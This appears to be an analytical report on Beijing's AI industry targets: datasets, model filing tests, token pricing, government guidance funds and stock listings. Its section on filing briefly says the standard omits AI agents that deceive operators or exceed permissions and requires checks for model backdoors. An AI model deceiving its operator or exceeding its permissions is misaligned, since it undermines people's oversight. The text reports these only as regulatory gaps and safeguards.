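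The city's economy and information technology bureau published a list of datasets that companies want, which gives a better idea of what makes data useful. For robots, companies asked for video with no missing frames, motion tracking accurate to within a millimetre and labels that are 99 percent correct. One entry requires all of a robot's sensors to be synchronised to within 16 milliseconds. A hand moving at one metre a second travels 1.6 centimetres in that time, so larger errors would teach the model to close the fingers in the wrong place.

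Data of this quality is slow to collect because the robots have to carry out real tasks. At a training centre in the west of the city, more than 100 humanoid robots assemble parts, arrange bed sheets and pick tomatoes, according to Shijingshan District Government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025). Another centre, in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area (often called E-Town), aims to be the first in the world to collect a million hours of good robot data. A million hours of video from one camera would take up about 2 petabytes when compressed. That is 2 percent of the city's target, but it could be worth more to a robot maker than all the rest of the data.

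The target responds to a real shortage of data. In 2024, researchers at CCID described Chinese training data as too scarce, too poor in quality and drawn from too few sources. They cited an estimate that Chinese made up 1.3 percent of the text on the world's websites, compared with 59.8 percent for English. CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a translation of a national draft policy, treats data as a growing bottleneck, particularly for robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

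### The data training base and the sandbox

Hospitals, factories and internet platforms hold a lot of useful data but have little reason to share it. A company can open a dataset to outside developers through the city's data training base, which certifies that it has done so. The company can then apply for a city award of up to 500,000 yuan, which depends on the dataset's size, quality, update frequency and results in use.

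E-Town pays more, up to 2 million yuan for a finished dataset, according to the district's application guide. Experts first score the dataset's legality, quality and effect in use. These criteria are better than a count of petabytes because they include whether anyone benefited from the data. The winner has to list the dataset on a platform the district chooses, although a catalogue entry is enough.

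The regulatory sandbox deals with legal uncertainty. A hospital may not know whether it can share patient scans with a model developer, even with the names removed, and the developer may not want to spend millions on a model that regulators could later reject. In the sandbox, they agree on conditions with the regulator and run a limited trial. Officials can use the results to write general rules. The September plan calls for wider use of the sandbox and for a platform that offers data, computing and models together. The city has apparently not published how many datasets or companies have gone through the sandbox, so its effect is hard to judge.

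Easier access to data also has political uses. Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, linked the national drive for "high quality datasets" to the government's aims of social control and national security. Hoffman was writing about a national data platform, but Beijing is building its data institutions within the same system.

### How a model gets through filing

A developer must file a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a criterion broad enough to cover most general chatbots. A company that uses a model only for its own staff does not have to file it, and one that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually needs only a lighter registration with the local authorities.

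The tests come from a national standard that took effect in November 2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). They begin with the training data. The developer samples each source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and must drop the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters the remaining data. Assessors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of filtered data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks a further sample of at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass. The developer must also get consent to use personal information and put someone in charge of intellectual property.

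The developer then writes at least 2,000 questions, covering 31 risks, to test the model's answers. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must contain none of these risks.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
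| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 20 |
| Unsuitable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

In a test of 2,000 questions, a model could give 200 unacceptable answers and still pass. But developers choose these questions to provoke bad answers, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

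Two more sets of at least 500 questions each test when the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one set and no more than 5 percent of those in the other, which includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects, because a model that declined them all would fail.

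The standard also covers the service around the model. Users must be able to stop the developer from training on what they type, for example through a setting no more than four clicks away. The developer must have staff to monitor the answers, a channel for complaints, and a procedure for testing the model again after a major update.

The developer then submits its assessment to the cyberspace office of its city or province. Officials there review the material and test the service themselves before passing the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, which makes the final decision. The companies have some influence over the rules, since Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and 01.AI helped draft the standard.

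### What filing leaves out

Filing is mainly a test of content. CSET noted that the 2024 document that preceded the standard covers some risks that are recognised internationally, such as bias and leaks of personal information, and others that are specific to China's censored internet.

The list of 31 risks has no separate entry for helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, although regulators could treat some such answers as threats to national security or as illegal content. It also does not cover an AI agent that deceives its operator or exceeds its permissions. The standard does require developers to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and to watch for attacks by users.

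The test mostly doesn't measure quality either. Developers must take steps to make answers more accurate, but the standard sets no minimum score for general knowledge or reasoning, so a filed model may be excellent or nearly useless. CSET also doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter requirements, because competition in China is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

Sun and Zhang reported that Beijing had 319 filed models by 24 September 2026, more than anywhere else in China. The city was still citing 241 in June, and Beijing Daily reported 259 in July. The count is cumulative, and one company can file several models, so it measures how many products have permission to enter the market, not how many have customers.

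The plan's safety governance action could fill some of the gaps. The digital economy plan calls for a laboratory where specialists attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and a "range" for testing models safely. It also covers ethics reviews, emergency procedures for model or computing failures, and a public right to appeal against decisions made by algorithms. A testing centre for data and AI security opened in March, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026).

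The July 2026 measures on AI agents added vulnerability scanning, security certification and special models that supervise other models. These matter more as agents spread, because an agent can place an order or delete a file, and checking its written answers would catch only some of the possible failures. Most of this is still only intended, and the city has not announced that a model must pass any of these extra tests before it goes on sale.

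### A hundred benchmark applications

The city has not published a definition of a benchmark application or a list of those that count so far, but it has said more about how it will pursue them. Lin Jianhua, a deputy director of the Development and Reform Commission, said at the July press conference that each city department would look after AI in its own industry and each district would choose at least one speciality, Beijing Fabu reported. The city also has nearly ten national centres for trying out AI products before full commercial use. It will pay up to 100 million yuan towards a selected project, twice the maximum in the 2024 plan.

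Robotics projects alone could meet the January target of 100. Beijing Municipal Government's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, the city's robotics plan, already called for at least 100 large-scale applications by 2027, along with 50 mass-produced products and total production of more than 10,000 robots. If the city counts the same projects under both plans, the January target adds little to the earlier one.

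Some of the robots are getting faster. The Beijing company Galbot opened its first robot-run kiosk in August 2025, when the robot took 46 seconds to fetch a cup of coffee. By June 2026 it took 18 seconds, according to Beijing Youth Daily, which raises its maximum from 78 cups an hour to 200. The newspaper also reported "several thousand" orders a day at a single kiosk, which is harder to believe. One robot working around the clock at that speed could fetch 4,800 items a day, so it would have to be busy for most of the day and night, unless the kiosk has more than one robot.

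In a parcel warehouse, a robot from another Beijing company, Robotera, sorts about 1,200 items an hour, which the newspaper described as close to human speed. A large courier company that had been a customer bought a stake in Robotera, and orders have grown to about a thousand machines at a time. A customer's decision to invest is stronger evidence than a demonstration, but the reports don't give the error rate or the cost per parcel, which a warehouse manager would want to know.

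Even successful robot sales would add little to the trillion-yuan target at first. If Beijing's companies sold 10,000 robots at an assumed price of 200,000 yuan each, they would earn 2 billion yuan, or 0.2 percent of the target. The robotics plan mentions an industry cluster worth 100 billion yuan. At the same price, reaching that would take half a million robots, or a lot of revenue from parts and services.

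Beijing already had a plan for AI in science for 2025 to 2027, which was the first local policy in China devoted to the subject, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025). The newer plan, for 2026 to 2028, concentrates on six fields: high-energy physics, materials, healthcare, life sciences, quantum technology, and crop and animal breeding. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the plan centers on a loop between computing and experiment. A model generates a design for an experiment, an automated laboratory carries it out, and the results go back into the model to generate the next design.

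DP Technology, a Beijing company, sells software for such laboratories. Its Uni-Lab-OS can control more than 1,800 models of scientific instrument, and a researcher can run a whole experiment by describing it in ordinary language. The number of compatible instruments indicates how many laboratories could use the software, but not whether they discover more with it.

Moonshot AI reported that its Kimi K3 model took two hours to finish a research programming task that would normally take a senior researcher one to two weeks. That is 20 to 40 times as fast, assuming a 40-hour week. The company chose the example, so the average gain is probably smaller. Faster research adds to AI revenue only when the laboratory pays for the model or software. Most of the benefit may appear years later, in the sales of a drug or battery company that the city doesn't count as an AI firm.

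### From tokens to yuan

In June 2026, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, charged 6 yuan per million tokens of input to its Doubao 2.1 Pro model and 30 yuan per million tokens of output, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Output costs more because the model generates it one token at a time.

A third price, of 1.2 yuan, applies to text the model has read before. An agent fixing a program sends the model the same files and instructions at every step, and the provider caches the results of the first reading to avoid repeating the calculation. Zhang Yaqi reports in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线* that the average price for programming and agent work is 1.96 yuan per million tokens. A mix of 92 percent cached text, 6.5 percent new text and 1.5 percent written answers would give almost exactly that price, so agents' enormous token counts come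 largely from rereading.

ByteDance reported that Doubao models processed more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, up from 120 billion in May 2024, according to Li Yutong (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*. That is a 1,500-fold increase in about two years. If customers paid 1.96 yuan for every million tokens, the calculation would be:

- 180 trillion tokens a day is 180 million units of a million tokens.
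- At 1.96 yuan each, they would bring in about 353 million yuan a day.
- Over 365 days, that makes about 129 billion yuan.

This would be an eighth of the trillion-yuan target from one family of models. But the 180 trillion also includes the free Doubao app and ByteDance's use of the models in its other products, neither of which earns money directly.

Outside customers accounted for roughly 15 percent of Doubao's token use in 2025, based on figures from the market research firm IDC. Customers of all Chinese public clouds used 1,944 trillion tokens that year. ByteDance's Volcano Engine had 49.5 percent of that, which is about 962 trillion, or 2.6 trillion a day. Doubao's total use grew more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, so it must have been a little under 18 trillion a day in mid-2025.

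| Share of the 180 trillion that customers pay for | Price per million tokens (yuan) | Revenue per year (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.96 | 129 |
| All | 0.98 | 64 |
| 15 percent | 1.96 | 19 |
| 15 percent | 0.98 | about 10 |

The lower price is for Doubao 2.1 Turbo, which costs half as much as Pro, and assumes the same mix of tokens. The bottom two rows give the most realistic estimates, although the paid share may have risen since 2025 as more companies began using agents. IDC may also leave out some paid use, such as models that run on a customer's own machines. Even so, 19 billion yuan is only about 3.5 percent of the 550 billion that Beijing's industry would have to add to reach a trillion.

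The number of companies that each use over a trillion tokens a year on Volcano Engine has doubled since the end of 2025, to more than 200. At 1.96 yuan per million, however, a trillion tokens costs less than 2 million yuan.

### The city's token factory

On 10 June 2026, the IT services company iSoftStone opened Beijing's first "token factory" in E-Town. A token factory runs AI models and sells their output by the token, so a small company can use AI without employing engineers to manage the machines. An ordinary AI data centre rents out chips, and its customers have to install and run their own models.

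The factory's output has fallen short of its reported capacity. At the end of June, Beijing Daily's *北京首座词元工厂日产1.4万亿词元* (2026) reported that the factory's daily capacity had passed 1.4 trillion tokens. When a reporter from the newspaper visited in late September, the factory was producing 300 to 500 billion a day and aimed to reach 1.4 trillion by the end of the year. The June figure was probably the first phase's theoretical capacity. Actual output was between a fifth and just over a third of that, either because some equipment was missing or because too few customers wanted the tokens.

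Half of the factory's tasks finish within six seconds and 90 percent within ten. At Doubao's average price, selling 500 billion tokens a day would bring in about 360 million yuan a year, and reaching the long-term goal of 10 trillion a day would bring in about 7 billion. The factory's current output is less than 0.3 percent of Doubao's volume. The factory is useful to small companies but too small to affect the city's total.

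Electricity does not seem to be the main cost of a token. Beijing produced about 5 million tokens per kilowatt-hour in 2025, so a million tokens took about 0.2 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that would cost 0.14 yuan, or about 7 percent of Doubao's average price. Most of the rest has to cover chips, buildings, staff and the cost of developing the model.

### The July measures and the token economy

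The city's ten measures on AI agents, published on 23 July 2026, are partly an attempt to find better ways to charge for AI than by the token. Officials want companies to sell agents as a service or charge for results. Under token billing, a provider that halves the number of tokens its model needs for a job loses half its income from that job. If the customer pays for each correctly processed insurance claim instead, the provider keeps the saving. But the two sides then have to agree on what counts as a correct result and who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

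The measures also support "one-person companies", whose founders use agents in place of staff. Districts may issue vouchers for tokens and agents, in addition to existing computing vouchers. E-Town already budgets 100 million yuan a year for each of computing, models and data. Vouchers help a new company try a product, but while they last, part of the provider's revenue is public money.

In September, the city followed with a plan for the "token economy", the business of producing, distributing and using tokens. According to Xinhua, the city will grade token factories by how many models they support, how fast they respond, how often they can reuse earlier results and how efficiently they use electricity. It will help the best ones with land, energy quotas and network connections. China News Service added that banks will develop loans for companies that buy tokens, and that software engineers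 will be able to retrain to make models run faster.

Officials acknowledged weaknesses in token counts. Chen Guangming of the economy and information technology bureau told Beijing Daily that some tokens are "spinning idle", meaning they use computing power without producing anything useful. Chen also said the same model can vary widely in answer quality from one seller to another. For example, a seller can cut its costs by storing the model's parameters at lower precision, and the customer may not notice until the answers get worse. The city therefore wants independent tests of token quality, but it will leave prices to the market.

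The bureau also forecast that the whole token economy could pass a trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030. To earn that much in a year from tokens alone, at 1.96 yuan per million, companies would have to sell about 1,400 trillion tokens a day, almost eight times Doubao's total use in June. But the forecast covers the "full industrial chain", which presumably includes chips, data centres and applications. It would then count some of the same money several times, as the city's AI total does.

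Officials say more than half of China's tokens come from Beijing. They appear to be counting the tokens of companies based there, since Doubao alone would need nearly all of the city's computing capacity. Where the tokens are generated may not matter for the trillion-yuan target, as long as the revenue goes to a Beijing company.

### Whether customers will pay

Demand for Beijing's models is growing. At the July press conference, officials said that annualised revenue at a number of companies had grown several times over, and in some cases more than tenfold. They did not name the companies, and such growth often starts from a small base. Zhipu, one of the city's best-known model developers, had revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024, according to its listing prospectus. Ten times that would be 3.1 billion yuan, about 0.3 percent of the trillion-yuan target.

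Foreign sales are among the more encouraging signs because Beijing's vouchers don't pay for them. After Zhipu released GLM-5.1 in 2026, its programming subscription sold so well abroad that the company raised the overseas price. Some foreign users then registered on the Chinese site, where the same subscription cost less than half as much. GLM-5.1's successor, GLM-5.2, led several international rankings, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index when it was released in July. Buyers abroad evidently want these models, but they also look for the lowest price.

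Prices are the main reason to doubt that revenue will grow as fast as use. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs almost 80 percent less to use than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Ifeng Tech's *豆包大模型2.1 Pro发布* (2026). Open models put further pressure on prices, since any cloud company with enough chips can compete with Moonshot AI by offering Kimi K3, if its licence allows. If the price of a token halves in a year, customers have to buy twice as many to keep revenue level. So far use has grown much faster than that, and the shortage of computing power gives providers a reason not to cut prices further.

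Consumers are harder to charge. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in mid-2026, more than twice as many as in the third quarter of 2025. Ifeng Tech's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese business outlet LatePost that more than 200 million people used the app every day, yet it earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. That is less than 0.005 yuan per user per day. ByteDance can afford this because it earns its money from other businesses, but smaller companies have to compete with a free product.

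Two of Beijing's leading developers are putting other goals ahead of quick revenue. Zhipu has told its staff that for the next two years it will prioritize artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) over short-term income from applications. In an internal letter, Moonshot AI named overtaking the leading foreign developers as its most important goal. These strategies may be sensible for the companies, but Zhipu's two years will end after the city's deadline for reaching a trillion yuan.

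## Government funds and private investment

Zhipu lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024, more than nine times its revenue. A company with such losses needs investors until its revenue covers its costs, and in Beijing many of the investors are governments. The January plan calls for industry investment funds of at least 200 billion yuan, which the city hopes to raise largely through guidance funds.

### How a guidance fund works

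In a private equity fund, one group of people gives money to another to invest, and both share the returns, according to the economist Lan Xiaohuan in The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*. A guidance fund has the same structure, with a government among the investors. The investors, called limited partners, put in money but do not run the fund. A general partner, usually a professional investment firm, chooses the companies and earns a fee and a share of any profit.

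The government typically contributes 20 to 30 percent of a guidance fund's target size and seeks the rest from other investors, according to Wikipedia's *China Government Guidance Fund*. Officials call this outside money "social capital". Much of it comes from state-owned companies and public banks, although the term suggests private investors.

Many guidance funds also invest in smaller "sub-funds", whose managers have to find more investors. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) reports that three city funds invited managers to apply in July 2025 and chose 17 sub-funds from 53 applicants. The city funds plan to contribute 4.71 billion yuan, about 21 percent of the sub-funds' total of 22.89 billion. Private investors can put money into a guidance fund or a sub-fund, or buy shares in a company alongside the fund.

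Officials are supposed to leave the choice of companies to the fund manager. Under Fujian province's fund rules (2025), for example, government departments generally do not take part in investment decisions or name specific projects. Officials can still influence which companies the manager sees. Shoucheng Capital, part of the state-owned Shougang group, helps manage Beijing's robot fund. It took recommendations from government departments, districts, experts and other investors, Zhang Shulin (2024) reported in the *China Securities Journal*. Its team of more than 20 people listed nearly 300 promising projects across the country, and the first investments went to ten companies.

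The partners normally share losses in proportion to what they put in. If the government invests 300 million yuan in a fund, other investors put in 700 million, and the fund ends up with only 800 million, the government loses 60 million and the others lose 140 million. To attract investors, however, some governments agree to absorb losses first. In this example, the government would then lose the whole 200 million, and the others would get all their money back. This makes it easier to raise money, but it gives the other investors less reason to check where the money goes.

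A fund gets its money back when a company lists on a stock exchange, or when another investor, the company or its founders buy the fund's shares. Beijing's city funds can last 15 years, which is long by Chinese standards. Xiamen's fund rules (2025), for example, raise the limit to 12 years for some funds that back young companies. A long life suits chip designers, who may need a decade to become profitable, but it also means nobody will know the final return on Beijing's AI investments until the late 2030s.

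### Which funds count towards the 200 billion yuan

The city has not published a list of the funds that count towards its target. Yang Xiuling's wording, as Wang reported it, does not require the money to be new or to go only to AI companies.

The largest possible source of government money is a group of city funds with a combined size of 100 billion yuan. Dou's *Beijing to Invest up to USD13.7 Billion in AI and Robotics Startups* described them in February 2025 as a single fund for AI and robotics. The technology site ijiwei reported more loosely that the money would focus on "AI, robots and other future industries". The 100 billion yuan is probably the total for the eight funds on the city's list of investment fields. Only two of these are for AI and robots, with one fund each. The other six cover information technology, healthcare, space and low-altitude flight, new materials, advanced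 manufacturing, and green energy.

Two newer funds could also count. In June 2026, nine city-owned companies and Daxing District set up a 22 billion yuan fund for advanced industries, the reform of state companies and the commercial use of new technology, according to Yao Yanan (2026) in *一周产业基金*. They also planned a technology sub-fund of at least 5 billion yuan. A 50 billion yuan fund for Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei had completed registration in March.

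| Fund | Announced size (billion yuan) | Reserved for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight city funds | 100 | Only one of the eight |
| State companies' fund | 22 | No |
| Its technology sub-fund | At least 5 | No |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund | 50 | Apparently not |
| Total | At least 177 | |

On this broad count, Beijing is already almost nine-tenths of the way to its target of 200 billion yuan. Counting only the AI fund and the robot fund, which have target sizes of 10 billion yuan each, reduces that share to a tenth. The true share is probably somewhere in between, because some of the other funds can also invest in AI. The healthcare fund, for example, covers AI for designing drugs.

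Even the broad count covers only announced sizes. After a government announces a fund, the partners commit money to it, usually in a signed agreement, and pay it in over several years. The manager then approves investments and transfers the money to companies, often in instalments. The amount that reaches companies can be much smaller than the announced size.

National figures suggest that government funds can manage much less money than their announced targets. Chinese guidance funds had a combined target size of 12.19 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, while government investment funds managed only about 4.5 trillion in mid-2024, according to *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (Yang Wanyu, 2025). The second figure is 37 percent of the first, but the two come from different counts, so the ratio is only a rough guide. At that ratio, funds announced at 200 billion yuan would manage about 74 billion.

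The total could also count some money twice. If a city fund puts 1 billion yuan into a 5-billion-yuan sub-fund, adding the two funds' sizes includes that 1 billion in both. The city could avoid this by reporting how much its funds have paid to AI companies, a figure it already publishes for the AI fund.

### The city AI fund's record

By the end of April 2026, the city's 10 billion yuan AI fund had approved investments of 6.458 billion yuan in 64 projects and paid out 4.613 billion, Beijing Youth Daily reported.

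The fund's investments have become much larger. In early 2024 a city official said that the first phase had included 26 projects worth 350 million yuan, or about 13 million each (Du, 2024, *Beijing goes all out to fund AI tech*). If those 26 are among the 64, the other 38 received approval for an average of about 160 million. The fund can invest in chips, data centres and training data as well as models and applications, and chip and model companies need far more money than a small software firm.

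The city credits the fund with drawing in more than 40 billion yuan of social capital. That is about 6 yuan for every yuan approved, or almost 9 for every yuan paid out. Officials use such ratios to show that a small amount of public money can attract a much larger amount of investment.

But the ratio does not show that the fund caused the other investment. Suppose a model developer is raising 700 million yuan and private investors have already agreed to provide 600 million. If the city fund supplies the last 100 million, the ratio is 6 to 1, although the private investors would have invested anyway. A fund can therefore achieve a high ratio by picking the most popular companies while changing very little. It may make more difference by backing a company that other investors have passed over, even if only one of them then joins.

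Some of the outside money is also public. In February 2026 the AI fund joined an 86.4 million dollar investment in the video-model developer Shengshu Technology, according to StartupIntros' *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund*. The other investors included Xiamen C&D Emerging Industry Equity Investment, which manages a Xiamen government fund. In the same week the AI fund helped finance a humanoid robot centre alongside Baidu and E-Town's state investment company. Counting the money from those two state-backed investors as social capital would overstate how much private investment the AI fund had attracted.

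It is also unclear which outside investments the city includes in the 40 billion yuan for 64 projects. That total is more than the 28 billion yuan that all of Beijing's AI companies raised in 2025. The fund has been investing since about the start of 2024, so both figures can be right, but only if the fund took part in many of the city's largest deals or the 40 billion includes money the companies raised at other times.

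In October, officials said that the eight city funds had approved investments in more than 100 companies during the first nine months of 2026 and drawn in over 420 billion yuan, Beijing News reported. This total is even harder to interpret than the earlier figures because it is more than four times the announced size of all eight funds. It also works out to roughly 4 billion yuan per company, compared with about 625 million per project for the AI fund. The officials may have counted the companies' planned spending on factories and equipment, which is separate from investment in their shares.

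### Why financing jumped in 2026

Beijing's AI companies raised 28 billion yuan in 243 deals in 2025, more than 40 percent of the national total. At the July 2026 press conference, officials said the companies had raised over 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than 30 percent of the national total, Beijing Fabu reported. The monthly average had risen almost sevenfold from 2025.

A few very large deals could explain much of the increase, but the officials did not name any. At the 2025 average of about 115 million yuan per deal, it would take more than 800 deals in six months to reach 95 billion yuan. The two February investments described above totaled about 1.3 billion yuan, and even at their average size, it would take well over a hundred deals.

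The city may also have counted more kinds of financing in 2026. The 2025 figure comes with a count of "investment events", a term that usually refers to investors buying shares in private companies. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) uses "financing" for the 2026 total, which could also include share sales on stock markets, bonds or bank loans. Zhipu's listing in Hong Kong in January raised about 4.3 billion Hong Kong dollars, which would be about 4 percent of the 95 billion yuan if the city counted it.

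Beijing's shares of the national total make the comparison look even less reliable. They imply that AI companies across China raised at most 70 billion yuan in 2025 and around 300 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors were certainly more enthusiastic in 2026, but a fourfold increase in half the time seems to reflect both a boom and a wider definition. The 95 billion is good evidence that Beijing's companies had much more money to spend, but it can't be used to measure how much faster private investment was growing.

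When a developer uses investment to buy from other Beijing AI companies, those purchases can count towards the trillion yuan even before the developer has any customers, although the investment itself does not count.

### Subsidies, vouchers and the national AI fund

Companies do not have to give up shares in return for a subsidy. The city's industrial programme of May 2025 offers up to 30 million yuan for leading AI models and for widely useful agents in manufacturing. It offers up to 50 million for major simulation projects and for pilot production lines that make AI devices, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Unveils 16 Measures to Boost AI-driven Industry Upgrades* (2025). Most recipients probably get less than the maximum. The largest award is the 100 million yuan available to selected projects under the July 2026 measures on agents.

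Help with computing costs, such as the city's vouchers, is more useful to a model developer day to day. Haidian district's draft measures for its AI industry, published for comment, would refund up to half of what a company spends on Chinese computing, with a normal limit of 20 million yuan a year. Under that limit, a developer with a bill of 400 million yuan would still pay 380 million. The district planned to spend no more than 300 million yuan a year on computing subsidies, enough for 15 companies at the limit.

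The same draft allows 300 million yuan a year for research (up to 30 million per project) and 50 million for data. A company that sells a dataset to an unrelated model developer could receive 30 percent of the sale price, up to 3 million yuan. TMTPost (2026) reported that in July 2026 the city also promised separate computing and data support for companies that develop AI for robots.

The value of discounted premises is harder to estimate because the city has not published a total. Haidian's AI Origin Community, where Zhipu spent its early years, now houses more than 300 AI companies. In E-Town, robot makers can share a 9,700 square metre site for small production runs instead of building their own. These arrangements save young companies rent and equipment costs.

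The national AI fund is much larger than the city's, with registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan. The authorities approved it in January 2025, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*, which also gives the capital figure. Its main backers are the third phase of the national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, and an investment firm under a Shanghai state asset manager. Beijing's companies can compete for its money, but the city does not control it. If the national fund counted toward the 200 billion yuan target, the broad count would exceed the target and make it almost meaningless.

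### Whether state investment works

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, is the closest study to Beijing's case. It compares government and private venture funds using records of investments in Chinese companies. Between 2000 and 2023, government funds invested about 184 billion dollars in 9,623 AI companies. These companies had looked weaker than those chosen by private funds, but they later grew faster. Private investors also tended to follow the government funds, especially when a company's local government had invested directly.

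These results support the idea that a government fund can find good companies that private investors have missed. But the investments in the study were not assigned at random. Local governments may have helped the same companies with contracts or land, and a small company can double its sales more easily than a large one. The benefit may also be smaller in Beijing than elsewhere, because the city's best AI companies easily get investors' attention. Government funds spread their money across more of the country than private ones, and they probably make the most difference in cities that private investors rarely visit.

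In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Colonnelli, Li and Liu tested what fund managers think of government money. They surveyed investors and managers who together handled nearly $1 trillion. Participants rated profiles of possible partners, in which the researchers randomly varied details such as government ties. The researchers used the ratings to match participants with real partners, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

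On average, private managers disliked investors with government ties, and the most successful managers disliked them most. The main reason seems to have been fear of political interference in decisions. State-owned managers did not share this dislike. Because the researchers varied the profiles at random, this is strong evidence about managers' preferences, although it doesn't show how their companies would perform. It suggests that a city fund may struggle to attract the managers it most wants.

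Whether the state runs a fund or only finances it also seems to matter. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021) found that companies were less likely to succeed when their backer was a general partner wholly owned by the government. This is a correlation, and such managers may take on harder cases. Still, it is a reason for concern in Beijing, where state-owned firms manage the 22 billion yuan fund and part of the robot fund.

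Critics also worry about crowding out, which happens when public money replaces private money instead of adding to it. A private investor might offer 100 million yuan for a tenth of a company. If a government fund pays the same for a twentieth, the private investor may withdraw. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), which draws on expert opinion and on data up to about 2019, described public funding for Chinese AI as apparently unlimited. It warned that this money could push professional investors into later funding rounds, when good companies are easier to recognise. Young companies would then lose the investors best at judging them.

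By mid-2024, state-controlled and partly state-owned institutions accounted for more than 80 percent of the money committed to Chinese private equity and venture funds, Yang Wanyu reported. This makes the 6-to-1 ratio of the city's AI fund look less impressive, because most of the available "social capital" is linked to the state. The share alone does not prove that the state crowded out other investors. Private and foreign investors had other reasons to leave, including political tension and the difficulty of selling their shares, and the state may have filled the gap.

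Buy-back clauses are a more direct problem for founders. They require the company or its founders to repay an investor if the company misses a goal, such as listing by a certain date. Suppose a fund invests 20 million yuan on condition that the company lists within five years or repays the money with 8 percent annual interest. If the company fails to list, it owes about 29 million yuan, probably when it can least afford to pay. The Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners estimated that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain such clauses, the Financial Times reported in 2024.

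The clauses make sense for the managers of state funds, who may face an investigation if they lose public money. But for founders, the clauses make an investment more like a loan. A founder who could lose a home if the company fails will probably choose a safe product over the kind of ambitious one the January plan is meant to encourage.

The central government has recognised some of these problems. The State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions* (2025) discourage cities from using funds to lure companies away from each other, and tell officials not to judge a fund by the loss on a single project or in a single year. *Govt investment funds to better spur innovation* (Wang Keju, 2025) reports that the policy also calls for easier exits and more tolerance of reasonable losses. National rules on where government funds may invest followed, instructing them to back young companies early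 and avoid crowding out private money. Beijing's 15-year funds fit this approach, but the city has not published their contracts, so it is unclear how many founders of the 64 projects would have to buy back the city's shares.

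## New stock market listings and unicorns

The January plan calls for at least ten new listed AI companies and at least 20 new unicorns in about two years. A listing usually ends the buy-back clauses in a company's earlier funding deals, and it raises money that the company does not have to repay.

### How a loss-making company can list

Most AI developers lose money, so they need an exchange that accepts unprofitable companies. Beijing's companies have three main choices: the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies; Hong Kong's exchange, which has special rules for "specialist technology companies", known as Chapter 18C; and the Beijing Stock Exchange, which serves small and medium-sized innovative companies. The table gives the main listing tests that a company without profits could use when the plan came out.

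| Test | Minimum market value | Revenue in the latest year | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR Market, research | 1.5 billion yuan | At least 200 million yuan | Research spending of at least 15 percent of revenue over three years |
| STAR Market, revenue | 3 billion yuan | At least 300 million yuan | None |
| STAR Market, technology | 4 billion yuan | None | A clear technical advantage, a large potential market and early results |
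| Chapter 18C, commercial | HK$4 billion | At least HK$250 million | Research at least 15 percent of operating spending |
| Chapter 18C, pre-commercial | HK$8 billion | Below HK$250 million | Research at least 30 or 50 percent of operating spending, depending on revenue |
| Beijing Stock Exchange, revenue | 800 million yuan | At least 200 million yuan | Research spending of at least 8 percent of revenue over two years |
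| Beijing Stock Exchange, research | 1.5 billion yuan | None | Research spending of at least 50 million yuan over two years |

In all these tests, a high market value makes up for a lack of profits. Bankers estimate that value from what investors will pay, so more companies qualify when AI shares are popular. The STAR Market's technology test was used mainly by drug developers until regulators opened it to AI companies in 2025.

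Loss-making companies can also qualify under Hong Kong's ordinary rules if they are worth at least HK$4 billion and have revenue of at least HK$500 million. Zhipu's 2024 revenue of 312 million yuan, or about HK$340 million, was too low for that but met the revenue requirement for a commercial company under Chapter 18C.

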